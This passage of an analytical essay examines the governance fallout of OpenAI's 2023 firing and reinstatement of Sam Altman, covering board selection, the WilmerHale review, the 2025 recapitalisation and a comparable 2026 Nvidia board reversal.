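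Employees read the posts, heard about the share sale and received Microsoft's offer within about three days. Nobody seems to have asked them systematically which had persuaded them, so we can't estimate more precisely how much each mattered. Sutskever, Toner and Murati all describe the choice as one about the company's survival, so criticism from investors alone is unlikely to have been decisive. Conway's private advice may have mattered more than his post, but the main evidence of its value is Altman's own account.

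### Who chose the new directors

Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman got his board seat back. The departing directors had insisted on an investigation of the allegations against Altman and had pressed for a new board independent enough to oversee it. WilmerHale later carried out the investigation.

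Altman had a large part in choosing the new board. On Tuesday 21 November he texted Nadella, Scott and Smith to ask whether particular candidates would be acceptable to them. GeekWire published many of the names after the court released a less redacted copy of the thread. Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Nadella opposed Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist who had sat on Amazon's board for fourteen years. Nadella admitted at the trial that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

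Altman then proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor handling the investigation into Altman himself. Smith thought Summers was too risky because he was "so mercurial." Altman replied that he would accept Summers given their conversations, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" McCauley later testified that she had worried about Taylor's deference to Altman when the board considered Taylor for a seat earlier.

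GeekWire describes Microsoft's role as close to a "shadow veto". Neither Greene nor Gordon joined the board, while Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined in 2024. But Summers was appointed despite Smith's objection. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was legally free to do so, but by Tuesday the directors badly needed a settlement that Altman and Microsoft would accept. Asked why he had proposed nobody with a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety had been the problem.

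Conway's name does not appear in the messages that GeekWire and Field quote from these exhibits. Musk's lawyers selected the documents to support a case against OpenAI and Microsoft, so they had little reason to look for him, and he gave much of his advice by phone and video. Still, the messages show that Microsoft's executives helped choose the directors, and they contain no sign that Conway did.

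## The debate over nonprofit control, from December 2023 to December 2026

### Early arguments over who was at fault

Altman's return settled who would run OpenAI, but not whether the directors had been wrong to fire him or whether any board in their position could have kept him out. Most of the arguments people still use appeared within weeks.

Khosla thought the resistance was justified. In a column for The Information during the crisis, he argued that the directors' misapplied belief in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people worry about AI, could have set back the technology's benefits. Toner rejected this account of their motives after leaving the board, writing that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Fortune,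 2023).

A better defence of the staff does not depend on what the directors believed. Employees knew Altman's work firsthand, would suffer most if OpenAI collapsed, and had no explanation from the board that could justify the risk. However, they had not seen Sutskever's memos, so they knew less than the directors about whether Altman had misled the board, though the directors chose not to tell them more.

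Scientific American's opinion essay *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, published soon after Altman's return, blamed "a conspiracy of extremely rich people" for defeating the nonprofit. It names Khosla as one of the powerful men who disliked the firing, but doesn't mention Conway. The essay exaggerates the investors' victory. It says OpenAI had to remove its entire board, but D'Angelo stayed. It also says venture capitalists and Microsoft now controlled the company, but Microsoft had gained only a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024. The essay plays down the employees' threat to quit, through which Thrive and Microsoft exerted much of their influence.

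That December, the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury argued in *How to Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that companies cannot police themselves and that OpenAI's new board looked like any other start-up's.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the legal philosopher John Tasioulas were more critical of the old board. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, they found it alarming that so much depended on four people who had explained themselves only vaguely. They called for a form of corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity, and did not want investors to take over. Their criticism applies to everyone involved in the crisis, since nobody had chosen the directors, the employees or Altman's friends to speak for humanity.

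### The WilmerHale review

Two of the new directors, Taylor and Summers, led a special committee that hired WilmerHale to establish what had happened. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with Toner and McCauley. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the review and gave Altman back his seat on the board.

WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", although his conduct did not require them to remove him. It also criticised them for acting quickly and without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

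The review's central findings are compatible with a justified dismissal, although Altman's supporters could cite it as clearing him. Boards often have good reason to dismiss people they could also justifiably keep. According to the summary, the directors had not fired Altman because they thought OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, its work was moving too fast or its finances were in trouble, or because of what it had told investors, customers and business partners. That list omits Altman's statements to the board itself, which the directors had complained about.

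OpenAI has never published a full report, and WilmerHale apparently gave its findings to Taylor and Summers orally. Outsiders therefore can't check how the firm tested the allegations in Sutskever's memos. The committee's independence was also open to question, because Altman had proposed that Taylor handle the investigation.

Lawyers can defend an oral report on the grounds that witnesses may speak more freely and that an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to obtain a written version. OpenAI had reason to worry about the latter, since Musk had sued it eight days before the summary appeared. But caution about litigation is a better excuse for an ordinary company than for a charity whose directors had just removed and reinstated its chief executive without a public explanation.

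### The exchange in The Economist

On 26 May 2024 the two former directors gave their account of why the structure had failed in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (Toner and McCauley, 2024). They had joined the board cautiously optimistic that OpenAI could be a model for others, but now believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments had to regulate AI.

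They argued that OpenAI was the company most likely to be able to govern itself because a charity controlled the business. If profit incentives could undermine even that arrangement, they reasoned, an ordinary company had little chance. The argument's weakness is that it rests on one attempt, which they had helped carry out, and a better-prepared board might have succeeded. They wrote about profit incentives in general, not about what Conway or any other individual had done.

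Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that Thursday, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). They did not accept the former directors' claims about OpenAI, cited the WilmerHale review, and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact. They also played down Toner's complaint about the release of ChatGPT, writing that OpenAI had launched it as a research project using a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

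This may explain why Altman did not think the release important enough to mention, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that he did not mention it. His openness with the new directors is also weak evidence of how he treated the old ones, since he had just lost his job over a lack of candour and had good reason to be careful.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, took Toner's side in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He argued that the old directors had shown good faith by agreeing to leave and restore Altman once almost all the staff were threatening to go. If they had been indifferent to the company's survival, they could have let it collapse. That is a fair answer to those who called them reckless, but it also suggests that the board was not prepared to act on Toner's remark on the Friday that destroying OpenAI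 could be consistent with its mission.

In 2024 Conway lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Conway's opposition to it does not show why he supported Altman the year before.

### Did this board simply do it badly?

In *Reflections*, Altman called the firing "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He wrote that he had learned the importance of a board with varied viewpoints and broad experience. An earlier commentary from the business school IMD described "desperate amateurishness" in the affair, during which OpenAI had two interim chief executives in five days.

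The directors could have prepared a fuller explanation, made sure that Murati would defend it, and agreed on a successor who was willing to stay. Their wish for secrecy made this harder, though they had told Murati of the plan the day before.

The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen open an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology with the episode and compare it to a film that ends with "a return to power for leadership". Similar events have occurred at Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, where the courts have ruled on the board's conduct.

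In 2014 Market Basket's board fired its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), a weeks-long employee walkout and a customer boycott nearly bankrupted the company. Demoulas got his job back when he and his sisters bought out their cousins for $1.6 billion. Staff could therefore defeat a firing even at a supermarket chain that had no controlling charity and no mission to protect humanity.

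Demoulas later fell out with his sisters, who used their majority of the votes to elect three outside directors. He refused to give the new directors even his mobile number. The board eventually suspended and then dismissed him. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*, the judge accepted that he was a good operator but wrote that this "is not the only dimension of a CEO's job". The business judgment rule protected the directors because they had acted in good faith. Under this rule, courts generally do not second-guess informed decisions that directors make in good faith and without a conflict of interest.

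OpenAI's nonprofit is also a Delaware corporation, and the ruling supports its former directors on one important point, that ChatGPT's success did not oblige them to keep Altman. According to a commentary on the legal website Mondaq, directors may also act before any harm occurs if they see a credible risk. But they may not deceive their fellow directors, or withhold important facts from them, to remove a manager. Brockman might have used this rule against the four directors who excluded him from the decision. They could have replied that the bylaws allowed a majority to act without a meeting or warning. No court has ruled on the question, and a court might treat a charity differently from a supermarket chain.

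Market Basket's board suspended Demoulas before deciding whether to dismiss him. If OpenAI's directors had suspended Altman first, they would have had time to investigate and a simple explanation to give the staff, but he would also have had time to gather support.

### What the recapitalisation changed

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the restructuring for more than a year and announced on 28 October 2025 that she did not object to a revised plan. The capped-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh its stated purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept control and became the OpenAI Foundation.

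OpenAI said the Foundation would own about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The Foundation also received the right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. OpenAI has since raised a lot of money, so these percentages have probably fallen.

The Foundation's control doesn't depend on the size of its stake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI promised Delaware that the Foundation could appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a new product. Delaware also required the company's directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. The California Department of Justice (2025) recorded in its signed agreement that the nonprofit would retain control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta,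 said OpenAI had also committed to prioritise safety and to remain in the state.

The main weakness is that the Foundation's board and the company's board began with almost the same members, including Altman. The exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, who sat only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors would not serve on the company's board, but the other directors could still outvote two people.

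Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the Foundation's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 firing of Altman is weak evidence against this view. It was arguably an attempt to impose those values, but it failed, and three of the four directors who tried it lost their seats.

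On 18 May 2026, Musk lost his lawsuit over OpenAI's original charitable purpose because he had brought his claims too late. The outcome did not settle whether OpenAI and Altman had betrayed that purpose, or whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

### Nvidia's board and Jensen Huang

In November 2026 the board of an ordinary company, the chip maker Nvidia, reversed itself in much the same way. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, resigned under pressure from the board on 11 November. According to *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* (Tian et al., 2026), he had misled directors about personal relationships, including one with the head of a major customer whom US officials suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. The chairman, Harvey Jones, said on 17 November that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but on 23 November it voted unanimously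 to reinstate him.

Huang's supporters behaved much as Altman's had. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, reported that many technology founders had lobbied for his return, and quoted Paul Graham as saying that everyone in tech thought the board had made a huge mistake "except the board". Nvidia's shares fell sharply in Huang's absence and were up about 34 per cent by midday on the day he returned.

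Nvidia's directors also faced a kind of pressure that OpenAI's never did. President Trump dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang and afterwards called his intervention "very important", according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (2026). It is hard to know whether the directors would have given way to the share price alone.

A week before the reversal, Whitehead and Nash (2026), in *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era*, had described Nvidia as a company whose chief executive was still accountable to an independent board, because he controlled less than 4 per cent of the votes. They contrasted it with companies whose founders have voting control, and cited Altman's reinstatement as a sign of how much leverage the people in charge of AI companies already had. Huang's return undermines their example but strengthens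 the point about Altman, who had no shares, since a chief executive does not need votes if enough people believe the company cannot do without him.

The two boards had different duties, however. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Kahn (2026), in *Incompetent or pragmatic?*, that a board's job is to create long-term value for shareholders, and that Nvidia's directors seemed to have done so, judging by the market's reaction. OpenAI's old board had a duty to the mission, so it could not have defended its reversal that way. It had to argue that saving the company served humanity better than holding out.

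Nvidia's directors also kept their seats, and Nvidia said their investigation would continue. OpenAI's departing directors secured an investigation too, but D'Angelo was the only one of the four who had fired Altman still on the board to receive its findings.

### Could a board fire Altman now?

As of December 2026, OpenAI is still privately held. In June it filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). By September Altman had ruled out a listing that year and said that "everything happening with safety" made it a bad moment (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). In November Brockman said the company expected to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

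The company's directors could legally dismiss Altman, and if they refused, the Foundation could replace them with people who would. But most of the people who would decide were chosen after his return, and many sit on both boards with him. Delaware's requirement that directors consider only the mission is limited to decisions about safety and security. It would help a board that fired a chief executive for lying about safety tests, but might not cover a more general loss of trust like the one in 2023.

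The Foundation now has a large financial interest of its own. In 2023 it reported only a few million dollars in receipts. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to further shares, including $140.2 billion in equity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. The figure comes from a tax filing and makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026).

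Suppose that firing Altman cut OpenAI's value by a quarter, a fall that Nvidia's rise on 23 November would have roughly reversed. The Foundation's equity would lose about $35 billion, more than 800 times the $41 million it gave away in 2025. Its directors could honestly regard that as a loss to the people the charity is meant to help. In 2023 investors had to pressure the nonprofit from outside, but now it would share much of their loss.

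Some of the other pressures may have eased. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, so OpenAI has more freedom to work with others. After a listing, employees could sell shares on the open market instead of depending on a single buyer like Thrive. But the share price would also react to the dismissal within minutes, and everyone at OpenAI would see it.

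OpenAI's employees can still leave, and its competitors would be eager to hire them. A dismissal of Altman would therefore probably last only if many employees had also lost confidence in him, or if the directors could publish evidence strong enough to persuade them.
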